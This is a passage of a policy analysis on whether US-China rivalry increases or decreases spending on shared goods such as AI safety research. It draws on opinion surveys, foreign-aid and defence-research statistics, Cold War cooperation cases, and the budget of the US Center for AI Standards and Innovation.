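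An article urging the United States to stay ahead of China changed opinions little. One that quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. A third article gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. It had little effect, so the Musk result may depend on the messenger or on chance. None of the articles changed support for cooperation much. On average, Americans weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation, and their answers on the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05). Many evidently saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it on safety.

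Later polls confirm that Americans care about leading in AI, though how many depends on the question. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called it extremely or very important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. RAND also found that people's concern about China taking the lead didn't depend on how familiar they were with AI, which suggests that the concern reflects their view of China more than their view of AI.

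Voters can want the United States to lead in AI and still want safety rules. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports a poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority of whom preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. Third Way (2026), a think tank, found that voters wanted to work with China where interests align, provided that the United States prevails on its core interests. These answers concern domestic regulation and cooperation in general, so a voter could support both and still object to paying for research that Chinese laboratories would use for free.

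In the largest recent study, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with randomly chosen features, and picked the one they preferred. A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, Americans showed no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

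The American and Chinese publics were the least interested in common rules, as one would expect if competition reduces support for cooperation. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not vary rivalry, and the United States and China differ from the other five countries in many other ways. The results also don't match those on trade, where the Chinese were more cooperative than the Americans. A country's position in the rivalry may affect opinion differently on different issues. It is also unclear whether Americans see their country as the leader in AI, since Pew Research Center found that 36 percent thought China was ahead and 12 percent thought the United States was.

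### From volunteers to governments

The winner's prize in the race experiment was worth £2, and a government deciding how to test an AI system has far more to lose. Larger stakes might make officials more careful, or make them mind defeat more. Governments can also talk to the other side, sign an agreement or inspect a laboratory, which most of these games forbid. Experiments with anonymous strangers therefore probably understate what two governments could arrange if they wanted to. They may also understate hostility, because the players had no history with one another. The exception is Weisel and Böhm's fans, whose enmity did affect their behaviour.

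The people who make policy differ from volunteers too. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. If officials resemble this group, samples of the general public make governments look more cautious than they are. Still, individuals make some of the relevant decisions. A scientist choosing whether to publish a safety finding faces much the same choice as a player who can help both groups or only one. Voters' opinions also limit what a government can give away.

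Laboratory averages are also a poor guide to what a single actor will do. Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport found that average contributions were close to the theoretical prediction in two of their three versions, but individual students often gave nothing in one round and all 50 tokens in another. With only two great powers in AI, erratic choices by one would not average out.

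## Statistics on rival donors and rival investors

The best data on how much rival powers give comes from foreign aid, because the United States and China both give it and researchers have tracked it by recipient country for twenty years. Aid isn't a public good, since a donor can choose who gets it. But both powers spend large amounts on it abroad, and it provides the strongest evidence that rivalry can raise such spending.

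### American aid where China is spending

Caiazzo, Panizza and Zazzaro (2026), in *Contesting Influence*, asked whether the United States gives more to a country when China does. They used data on about 16,000 Chinese development projects and 26,000 American ones from 2000 to 2019. Chinese commitments grew by about 11 percent a year and American ones by 5 percent, and the two countries' choices of recipients became more alike.

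Comparing Chinese and American aid figures would prove little about how one affects the other, because an earthquake might bring in both donors, or China might move in where the United States was pulling out. Caiazzo and colleagues find almost no direct relation between Chinese and American aid after controlling for lasting differences between countries and the general level of aid in each year. They therefore needed a reason for Chinese aid to change that was unrelated to the recipient's needs or American plans.

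To test whether Chinese aid causes American aid to rise, Caiazzo and colleagues use an instrument, which is an outside source of variation in Chinese aid. Theirs comes from China's heavy industry. Chinese factories often make more steel, iron, aluminium, cement and glass than the country uses, and building roads and dams abroad uses some of the surplus. The surplus varies from year to year, and Chinese aid tends to rise after a large one. Little of the extra money goes to countries that recognise Taiwan, because China favours those that do not. The researchers can therefore check whether, after a large surplus, American aid also rises more in the countries that China favours. If it does, and if the surplus gives the United States no other reason to favour the same countries, Chinese money is the likely cause.

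When the index of overproduction rises by one point, the logarithm of Chinese aid rises by 0.682 more in a country that never recognised Taiwan than in one that always did. The logarithm of American aid rises by 0.203 more. Dividing one by the other gives the American response to a 1 percent increase in Chinese aid:

$$\frac{0.203}{0.682} \approx 0.30 \text{ percent}$$

Caiazzo and colleagues give 0.33 in their introduction and 0.297 in their main table. If China has committed \$200 million to a country and the United States \$100 million, a further \$20 million from China would lead to roughly \$3 million more from the United States.

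The estimate is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.63. Estimates that use three-year averages, remove the influence of world commodity prices or count only the most concessional aid range from 0.30 to 0.33, but they rely on largely the same data.

One of the paper's checks also raises a doubt. Fourteen countries broke off relations with Taiwan during the period. Chinese aid to them rose in the years before the break and then levelled off, while American aid stayed flat. Caiazzo and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States does not react to the break itself, as their method requires. But if American aid generally follows Chinese aid, it should have risen in these countries too. Fourteen cases are too few to settle the matter, but according to the paper, the estimate applies best to countries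 where recognition of Taiwan is contested.

The case for rivalry as the motive is that the United States reacted more strongly in countries that voted with it at the United Nations, bought large amounts of American exports or hosted a large share of the American troops in their region. A shared response to poverty or disaster would not obviously produce that pattern.

Caiazzo and colleagues also looked at how often the United States and China voted the same way on UN resolutions that mattered to Washington. Over the whole period, disagreement made no significant difference to the American response. After Xi Jinping became head of the Chinese Communist Party in November 2012, the response was stronger in years of greater disagreement. They call this result "suggestive rather than definitive". The effect is also small, since on their coefficients a fall in shared votes from 30 percent to 10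 percent after 2012 would raise the response only from about 0.38 to 0.41.

Their appendix contains a model of why rivals would spend in this way. Two powers want a third country to adopt different policies, and each devotes aid or diplomatic pressure to getting its way. The country settles on a compromise weighted by what each power spends. If the powers are evenly matched, each spends

$$a = \frac{\gamma \Delta^2}{8}$$

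where $\Delta$ is the distance between the policies they want and $\gamma$ is how much each cares. Doubling the distance quadruples the spending, yet the policy still ends up halfway between the two positions. A power that is badly outmatched in a country responds to more spending by its rival with less of its own.

Caiazzo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other explanations, such as a shared interest in regional stability or shocks that affect both donors. Their method also removes the effect of anything that raised or lowered American aid everywhere in the same year. It can therefore show that the United States directed more aid to certain countries, but that money may have been diverted from other countries.

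### Whether rivalry raises the total

The better evidence on total aid comes from the Cold War. *Foreign aid* (Boschini and Olofsgård, 2007) covers 17 Western donors from 1970 to 1997 and uses the Soviet bloc's military spending to measure how threatened they felt. Aid fell substantially in the 1990s, although the end of the Cold War could in theory have increased it, because a smaller threat frees money that governments would have spent on defence.

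In the working version of their paper, Boschini and Olofsgård estimated that a 1 percent rise in Eastern military spending was associated with a 0.4 to 0.6 percent rise in Western aid during the 1970s and 1980s. The link disappeared in the 1990s. Donors' budget deficits and their new aid to eastern Europe did not explain the decline in aid. The effect was largest for the United States, and they found no significant effect for Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which gave generously for their size. In the published version, they found no robust change in which countries received the aid.

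This is direct evidence that rivalry can raise total aid rather than only redirect it. The evidence is weaker than a panel of 17 countries suggests, because every donor faced the same threat, which provides only one observation a year. When Boschini and Olofsgård correct for this, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level. Other changes around 1990 could also have contributed to it.

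Fleck and Kilby (2010), in *Changing aid regimes?*, find that American aid rose again during the War on Terror. But for the main recipients, the weight that the United States gave to need fell steadily, after rising for 35 years. A security motive can thus increase the aid budget while directing it away from the countries where it would do the most good.

Recent figures are harder to square with the idea that rivalry keeps donors generous. OECD figures in Malay Mail's *Global aid plunges 23pc to record low in 2025* (2026) show that American aid fell by 56.9 percent in 2025, during a trade war with China. Total aid from the major donors fell by 23.1 percent, the largest annual drop on record. Germany narrowly replaced the United States as the largest donor. An OECD official quoted in El País' *La ayuda al desarrollo registra el mayor desplome de su historia* (2026) said that another fall in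 2026 would be the third in a row, which had not happened since 1993 to 1995, soon after the Cold War ended. By November, Otterstedt and De Fraia (2026) were citing a projected fall of 6.9 percent for 2026 in *Aid is shrinking*.

The Trump administration argued that much of this aid did not serve American interests. Rivalry raises aid only if a government believes that aid wins influence, and a new government may not believe this. Governments may also spend the money on arms. Military budgets have been growing while aid shrinks, and Tian (2026) discusses this contrast in *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance*.

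### What competition does to the kind of help

Studies of Africa disagree about whether Western donors responded to China. Kilama (2016), in *Evidences on Donors Competition in Africa*, found that between 2000 and 2011 the G7 countries gave more bilateral aid to African countries with more Chinese aid and projects. Humphrey and Michaelowa (2019), in *China in Africa*, found that the World Bank's and African Development Bank's total lending by country changed little in response to Chinese activity. They saw shifts only in countries well off enough to borrow on less generous terms. An earlier version, Humphrey and Michaelowa (2018), reported that traditional government donors hardly changed their funding levels either, which fits poorly with Kilama's result.

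Zeitz (2021), in *Emulate or differentiate?*, reported that the World Bank imitates China's preference for infrastructure, but later discovered a coding error. With the error corrected, the result no longer holds for infrastructure projects as a whole, only for those without a governance component, such as support for public administration. Zeitz argues that this narrower measure is better because Chinese infrastructure projects have no such component either. The argument is reasonable, but the result deserves less confidence because Zeitz adopted the narrower definition after the first one failed.

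If Zeitz is right, the World Bank responded to competition by making its projects more like China's, leaving out the parts about how governments are run. Caiazzo and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hernandez, that the Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to loans in African countries that also received Chinese money. They also cite Barthel and others' finding that donors who compete for export markets compete in aid for infrastructure and production, but not in aid for social projects. A recipient with two competing donors can ask for the projects it prefers, which may not be the ones that benefit other countries.

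Washington has also created programmes to compete with Chinese finance. *The Latecomer's Challenge* lists a 2018 law to draw private capital into poorer countries, a G7 infrastructure plan launched in 2021 and an Export-Import Bank programme for American exporters. These are evidence that rivalry affects decisions, though programmes that have to attract private investors may deliver much less than governments promise at launch.

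### Defence research and private research

Rivalry also increases spending on military research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) found that when a government pays for 10 percent more research in an industry, companies in that industry increase their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent. Economists call this crowding in. The opposite effect, in which military research takes scientists away from private laboratories, could shrink the supply of open research.

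Moretti and colleagues used data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years and a survey of French firms. Governments may support industries that are already struggling or booming, so Moretti and colleagues too needed an instrument. They used changes in defence research budgets caused by wars, elections and terrorist attacks. These changes happen for reasons unrelated to most industries' prospects, and they affect aerospace far more than textiles. The researchers estimated that \$3.0 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led companies to spend a further \$1.9 billion. Among French firms, one extra euro of public money led to about 85 cents of private money.

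Moretti and colleagues found that, in most versions of their analysis, publicly funded research in one country increased private research in the same industry in other countries, especially those with similar technology. Privately funded research either had no effect on private research abroad or discouraged it. They suggest that the difference may arise because governments require publication or fund more basic work. This supports public funding of AI safety research, as long as the government allows the results to be published.

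This result is a poor basis for forecasts about the United States and China, however, because the countries in the data are mostly friendly to one another and do not include China. Crowding in also depends on industry finding more researchers, and experienced AI safety researchers may be hard to find quickly. The figures measure the amount of research, not its purpose, so a larger military AI budget could draw in a great deal of private work on more capable systems and very little on safety. Moretti and colleagues caution that they did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research.

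### Clean energy as a by-product of rivalry

A solar panel is a private good, but the reduction in emissions benefits every country. A government can therefore supply a public good by subsidising solar factories, even if it only wants to win markets. Kennard and Melnick (2025), in *Divergent Decarbonization*, argue that China has done this on a very large scale, and that its subsidies helped make clean technologies commercially viable around the world.

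After the American election of November 2024, Chinese makers of clean technology gained value on the stock market, while American ones generally lost it. Investors apparently expected American withdrawal to leave more of the market to Chinese firms. When countries compete for markets, a competitor's retreat can be a reason to do more. But share prices show only what investors expected, and German firms mostly lost value or showed no clear change, so a retreat by one power does not help every other supplier.

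Noah Gordon, writing in IP Quarterly, calls this "catalytic competition". He argues that Congress would not have passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest American climate investment, without concern that China was ahead. Joe Manchin, the senator with the deciding vote, said he feared relying on Xi Jinping for critical minerals. But this concern did not protect the act for long, as Kennard and Melnick report that the Trump administration moved to halt key parts of it within months of taking office.

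Rivalry has also hindered investment. Gordon cites Virginia's governor, who stopped efforts to attract a Ford battery plant because of its links to Chinese technology. Gordon also points out that competition helps add clean energy but doesn't help keep fossil fuels in the ground, since nobody profits directly from leaving them there.

Similarly, competition for customers encourages work on AI reliability but not longer testing before release. But reliability work carries a risk that making solar panels cheaper does not, because more reliable systems may also be more capable and therefore more dangerous.

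### Giving in order to be seen

Pu (2026) argues in *Signaling status through public goods* that great powers pay for things that benefit others to show that they are fit to lead, as well as for influence and profit. The earlier two-state illustration represented this desire for standing with $s$.

In Pu's comparison, China sets agendas but avoids burdensome long-term obligations, while the United States concentrates on areas that anchor the international system and withdraws from roles that redistribute resources. Both provide visible goods, but other states doubt that they will keep doing so and do not follow them. Pu calls the result a "global leadership deficit".

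*Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* offers a more hopeful account, in which the two rivals specialize, China in public goods related to trade and the United States in those related to international security. Pu would object that two powers can each supply something useful without making the lasting commitments that a system needs. Neither work measures how much the two powers would provide if they were not rivals.

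### Which safety work resembles aid

A donor chooses who receives its aid, and the recipient knows who gave it, whereas a published safety finding reaches everyone, including the rival, and nobody has to offer a vote or a military base in return. The motive that Caiazzo and colleagues describe therefore applies poorly to published research and much better to help that one government gives another. The last column of the table is an inference from the cases above, since nobody has tested it on AI safety.

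| Safety work | Can the giver choose who benefits? | Closest case above | Likely effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training foreign officials and researchers | Largely | Aid to contested countries | More, especially for friendly countries |
| Testing AI systems for another government | Largely | Development-bank projects | More, perhaps with fewer conditions |
| Reliability that customers pay for | Partly | Clean technology | More |
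| Published safety findings | No | Publicly funded research | More only if budgets grow and governments allow publication |
| Longer testing before release | No | Leaving fossil fuels in the ground | Less |

Training and testing can also benefit countries that the giver did not choose. If American specialists help a government find and fix weak safeguards in the AI systems its hospitals and banks use, attackers lose an easy route to systems elsewhere, including in China. Competition for influence could then give both rivals some shared protection that neither intended. China's AI diplomacy (covered in the section on multilateral bodies) is an obvious place to look for this effect.

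The aid record gives reasons for caution about this route. The American response to Chinese aid was strongest in countries already politically close to the United States, which may not be where safeguards are weakest. A government that can choose between two offers of help may prefer the one that involves less scrutiny of its own use of AI, much as borrowers may have preferred loans with fewer conditions. The supply of specialists who could train foreign officials also cannot grow within a year, as an aid budget can if a legislature votes for it.

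Publication can also win influence. If a government releases good testing software, other countries may build their rules around it and come back for advice. Rivals could compete to have their free tools adopted while each used what the other released, which would be the closest parallel in safety research to the market for solar panels.

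## Cold War cases of shared goods between rivals

Cold War aid budgets suggest that rivalry can raise spending on countries a donor wants to win over. Persuading a state to pay for something that also benefits its opponent is harder, but the United States and the Soviet Union funded such projects several times. Case histories show how projects like these overcame the rivalry or failed to, but not how often either happens.

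### Smallpox

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. Eradicating smallpox is close to a pure public good and, like controlling other infectious diseases, a weakest-link one.

The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), rejected the idea of eradicating smallpox in 1953, according to the Center for Global Development. The Soviet Union had left the WHO by then. It returned in 1958, and its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign at that year's assembly in Minneapolis. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* explains why the Soviet Union wanted one. It had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but hundreds of cases a year still came in across its long borders with countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Countries without smallpox had to keep vaccinating indefinitely, and Zhdanov argued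 that a joint campaign would cost much less. He promised 25 million doses a year of a freeze-dried vaccine that kept in hot climates.

The American delegation said almost nothing about the proposed smallpox programme. The United States was paying for a WHO malaria campaign that had no role for the Soviets, and American officials thought Moscow could support that campaign if it wanted to cooperate. The World Health Assembly adopted the smallpox programme anyway in 1959. Without American money, the programme had a budget of \$100,000 to \$200,000 a year, with one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

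The United States changed its position in 1965, when President Johnson announced that it would help to end smallpox by 1975. By then, the malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, and the war in Vietnam was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. Johnson presented such programmes abroad as a way to rise above the Cold War, while one of his officials defended them at home by arguing that disease and poverty breed communism.

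*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of the WHO's official history of smallpox eradication, reports about \$98 million in international assistance between 1967 and 1979, including \$34 million from the WHO's regular budget. The United States gave \$25.0 million on top of its WHO dues, Sweden \$15.7 million and the Soviet Union \$8.8 million. The countries that still had smallpox spent roughly another \$200 million.

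The Soviet figure is misleadingly low because most of the Soviet contribution was vaccine. Donors priced their own vaccine donations, at an average of \$17 per thousand doses, while production in industrialised countries cost \$30 to \$40. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses directly to other countries between 1958 and 1979. At \$30 to \$40 per thousand, they would be worth \$42 million to \$56 million, more than the American contribution. The comparison is rough, since the Soviet total includes nine earlier years and Soviet production may have been cheaper.

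Smallpox eradication cost little compared with its benefits. Vaccination, border checks and lost working time cost the United States about \$150 million in 1968 alone, so it could have paid for the entire campaign and recovered the money in about two years. That put it in the position of the largest member of Olson's privileged group, yet the programme was short of money almost to the end. In February 1976, when the only known cases were in Ethiopia, the programme's American director, Donald Henderson, wrote that he could not fund the work there beyond April or May. Ordinary free riding and disappointment over malaria eradication explain the shortage better than rivalry does, since both superpowers had supported the campaign for years.

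Sweden did much to fill the gap, giving more than \$9 million for India between 1974 and 1976, when the campaign there was proving far harder than expected. A small country outside the rivalry could therefore make a large difference, but its money added to a programme that already had Soviet vaccine and American staff.

Manela argues that the WHO served as a "neutral receptacle for the credit" that neither superpower would have conceded to the other. Soviet officials at first objected to an American director. Henderson made a point of crediting them with the idea and dealt privately with faults in their vaccine. After approving the programme, leaders on both sides took little further interest in it, which left health officials free to work together. Manela also warns that the documents show a more fragile relationship than Henderson remembered. The official history has a similar weakness,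 because Henderson and the Soviet official Ivan Ladnyi helped write it. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) examines the decade before 1967 and the intense diplomatic negotiations over the programme.

Competition for influence prompted the Soviet proposal and later helped win American support. It also contributed to a seven-year delay, and smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967. An earlier start might not have saved as many lives as that figure suggests, because Zhdanov wanted compulsory vaccination of whole populations, while the campaign eventually succeeded by finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them.

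### Polio

The polio trials were closer to an exchange. Albert Sabin, an American virologist, had developed an oral vaccine, but so many Americans had already received an earlier one that he could not find enough unvaccinated people to test his own. The Soviet Union had a spreading epidemic and a large unvaccinated population. *Major Power Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats* (Jones, 2021) describes how the State Department and the Soviet Foreign Ministry arranged in 1956 for Sabin to work with two Soviet virologists, Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoli Smorodintsev.

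In 1959 Soviet doctors gave the oral polio vaccine to about 10 million children. After that trial succeeded, the government ordered it for everyone under 20, some 77 million people. The WHO confirmed that the vaccine was safe, and most of the world adopted it. Vargha, in *The Socialist World in Global Polio Eradication*, notes that Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Cuba were also among the first countries to use it, and traces the later campaign to eradicate polio to this period.

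The vaccine had no obvious military use, and scientists were the main channel between the two sides. Distillations, a history of science magazine, attributes the work to each superpower's domestic concerns more than to a wish to help the world. Neither side could free ride, because Sabin needed a trial population and the Soviet Union needed a vaccine. The case is therefore a poor guide to goods that one country could supply alone.

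### The Geophysical Year and Antarctica

During the International Geophysical Year, from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from 67 countries studied the earth, oceans, atmosphere and sun together. The International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental body, coordinated the work, and each country paid for its own part. The US Congress appropriated more than \$40 million, and the armed forces provided much of the transport. Participants sent their measurements to data centres in the United States, the Soviet Union and several other countries, so both rivals held copies.

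The superpowers funded some of the most expensive work of the International Geophysical Year because they were military rivals. Each had promised to launch a satellite as part of it. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, it also showed that it had a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The first American satellite followed in January 1958, and its instruments led to the discovery of the earth's radiation belts. The two governments could share findings like this without revealing how their rockets worked.

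In December 1959, twelve countries that had worked in Antarctica signed a treaty reserving the continent for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, calls for the exchange of scientific results, and lets the main parties inspect any station at any time. Seven of the twelve claimed territory there. The treaty neither recognises nor cancels those claims, so no country had to give one up to sign.

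The Antarctic Treaty mostly supplies restraint. The superpowers gave up little by agreeing to it, because neither had weapons there to remove and a race to build bases would have been expensive for both. Inspection meant that neither had to trust the other's claims of compliance.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents people without its code from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. American officials also wanted Soviet weapons to have good controls, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviets would copy it.

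Publicising the idea took almost no effort and needed no agreement. Handing over designs would have been riskier, because they might have revealed how to defeat the American locks or how the weapons worked. Even a perfectly safe lock can have military value, since a government that trusts its controls may spread its weapons more widely or keep them readier to fire. It is unclear how much the American disclosures influenced the locks that the Soviet Union later developed.

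RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the case to AI. The United States may again want to make a competitor safer for its own protection, but helping China make its AI safer could also advance Chinese capabilities. The paper therefore suggests that it may be wiser to avoid technical cooperation and focus on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. This approach is more cautious than the one the United States took in 1962, when it disclosed a technical principle but withheld the details.

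RAND also argues that contact between experts makes later cooperation easier. American and Chinese nuclear scientists have been in contact since the diplomatic opening of the 1970s. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that their exchanges covered nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security, and that the United States was far ahead in all of them. But this contact was easy to disrupt. Exchanges between their weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

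### Reactor accidents

A reactor accident can contaminate neighbouring countries and turn voters in other countries against nuclear power, so operators benefit from one another's safety. Yet the Soviet authorities concealed accidents even from their own plant staff. Fuel melted in a reactor near Leningrad in 1975, and operators of similar reactors learned little about it. The design came from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, which helps explain the secrecy.

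A reactor of this type exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident publicly until two days later, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout. In August, Soviet experts gave foreign specialists a detailed account at a meeting in Vienna. In September, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for civil nuclear energy. One requires states to report accidents that could affect other countries, and the other covers emergency help. The reporting requirement does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons.

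The companies and agencies that run reactors went further and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989. Members pay dues, inspect one another's plants and exchange reports on things that went wrong. They keep most of this confidential because they think operators will admit more to colleagues than to the public. The information is a club good, but operators from both rival powers were members, and safer reactors benefit everyone who lives downwind of them.

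Chernobyl was probably only one reason for this change. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was already seeking better relations with the West, and the same accident ten years earlier might have led to less openness. Still, the fallout made secrecy harder, because any country with a radiation detector could tell that something had happened.

### A weapons programme beside the health work

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that American and Soviet negotiators removed two provisions from the British draft, a ban on research and a right to inspect sites. The two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme.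 That programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, among them reserve plants that could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to do so.

The expansion took place during the smallpox campaign. The Soviet health ministry, whose deputy minister had first proposed eradication, ran some of the weapons facilities. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the Soviet military had turned the smallpox virus into a weapon. In the early 1970s, virus from an open-air test infected a scientist on a research ship, and an outbreak followed in the ship's home port. Eradication made this weapon more dangerous because countries stopped vaccinating.

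Zilinskas attributes much of the expansion to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov apparently concluded that the government would pay to modernise it only if he stressed its military uses. Distrust also contributed, as the KGB told weapons scientists that the United States was still running an offensive programme. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial.

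Until 1971, American agencies had encouraged this suspicion by using a double agent to tell Moscow that their weapons work was continuing in secret. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to expand the programme. The Convention gave neither side a way to check on the other, and Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989. By July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats had pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it down, without success.

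### Which conditions recur

The table compares the cases on five conditions that might explain why rivals supplied a shared good. The entries are judgements, and historians could dispute several of them.

| Case | Cost to the rivals | Military value of what they shared or gave up | Channel | Standing for the giver | Shock beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Low | Low | WHO | High | None, but the malaria campaign was failing |
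| Polio | Low | Low | Scientists | Some | Epidemics in both countries |
| Geophysical Year | High for satellites | Low for data, high for rockets | Scientific unions | High | None |
| Antarctic Treaty | Low | Low | Treaty with inspections | Some | None |
| Nuclear locks | Very low | Low for the idea, high for designs | Public speech | Little | Cuban missile crisis |
| Reactor safety after 1986 | Low | Some | IAEA and operators | Some | Chernobyl |
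| Ban on biological weapons | A saving | High in Soviet eyes | Treaty without inspections | Some | None |

The explanation that best fits the record is that the rivals cooperated on work with low military value. Where part of a project was sensitive, as with rockets and nuclear weapon locks, they shared only the rest. The Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons, which required it to give up something its military wanted, even though complying would have saved money.

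Low cost helped but was evidently not enough to secure American support. The smallpox programme was cheap from the start and had a neutral channel, yet the United States gave it little support for seven years, partly because the Soviet Union would have received the credit. The desire for prestige therefore led the Soviet Union to offer more and the United States to hold back, until Johnson wanted a success of his own.

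A shock doesn't reliably produce cooperation either. Jones points out that China distrusted international help during the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak, and that Covid-19 led the major powers to compete. Both outbreaks began in China, which made information about them a matter of national sovereignty. The Chernobyl accident also happened on one rival's territory, but other countries could measure the fallout themselves. An AI accident inside a company or a ministry might leave nothing for other countries to measure.

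Jones also doubts that work on shared problems makes rivals trust each other, and recommends treating such work as a negotiation between distrustful parties, with independent checks. The contrast between Antarctica and the biological weapons ban supports using checks, as do the race models in which hidden progress undermines restraint. But checks matter most when one side loses something if the other cheats, and Soviet doctors could test Sabin's vaccine without an inspector verifying his motives.

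### The problem of selected cases

People remember the smallpox campaign because it succeeded. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* notes that it is the only success among seven attempts to eradicate a human disease. A list of famous joint projects will be full of cases where cooperation worked, and whatever those cases have in common will look like the reason it worked.

Some well-known proposals for cooperation failed. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and in 1955 it proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet Union rejected both. In 1963 President Kennedy suggested a joint expedition to the moon, which never happened. These proposals were costly or militarily sensitive, so their failure fits the list of conditions. Jones adds that there were "just as many instances of noncooperation on nuclear issues" as of cooperation,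 citing the superpowers' failure to treat India's and Pakistan's weapons programmes as a common concern. The reminder is useful, but he does not count the cases systematically.

An invented example shows why a count matters. Suppose historians found 50 proposals, of which 5 succeeded, and all 5 successes were cheap.

| | If 40 of the 45 failures were also cheap | If only 5 of the 45 failures were cheap |
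|---|---|---|
| Cheap proposals that succeeded | 5 of 45 (11%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Expensive proposals that succeeded | 0 of 5 | 0 of 40 |

The successes look the same in both columns. But in the left column, cheap proposals usually fail, and there are too few expensive ones to tell whether cost matters. In the right column, it matters a great deal.

A reliable count of successes and failures would need a list that includes obscure proposals as well as famous ones, such as every proposal for a shared good that either superpower made to a UN agency or to the other between 1945 and 1991. Minutes of the World Health Assembly would supply many of the health proposals. Researchers would also have to choose when to judge each outcome, since smallpox eradication looked like a failure in 1964 but had succeeded by 1980. The people rating each proposal's cost and military value should not know its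 outcome, because hindsight would make the successful proposals seem lower in both.

Officials also dropped some ideas before proposing them, which only internal files could reveal. Zilinskas notes that the Soviet documents on biological weapons are still classified, so any count would be least complete for the most sensitive subjects. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would need a similar list for countries on good terms, such as the United States and France. If proposals between such countries failed just as often at the same cost and sensitivity, the superpowers' hostility would not explain the failures.

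## What the United States and China spend and why

Most projects that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to share were cheap, and government work on AI safety has also been cheap so far. The main US office for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. CAISI received \$10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

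That money covers all of CAISI's work, including standards and tests of foreign models, so CAISI spends less than that on safety research. The figure also excludes any safety research that universities do with grants from other agencies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about \$15 million because it adds half of a \$10 million loan from a federal modernisation fund. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and about a sixth according to Transformer. The two estimates roughly agree if Transformer's includes the loan.

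In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish CAISI in law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The vote was unanimous, and the bill would authorise \$20 million a year. If it passes, Congress will still have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about \$100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he proposed that sum in committee and then withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer reports that another committee had set a \$20 million ceiling, and that a rule against exceeding it stopped the increase before anyone formally introduced it. Members did not vote the increase down in either account, and the committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it.

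### How CAISI lost influence

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer links this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, the AI company where Burns had worked. Morris reports in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily.

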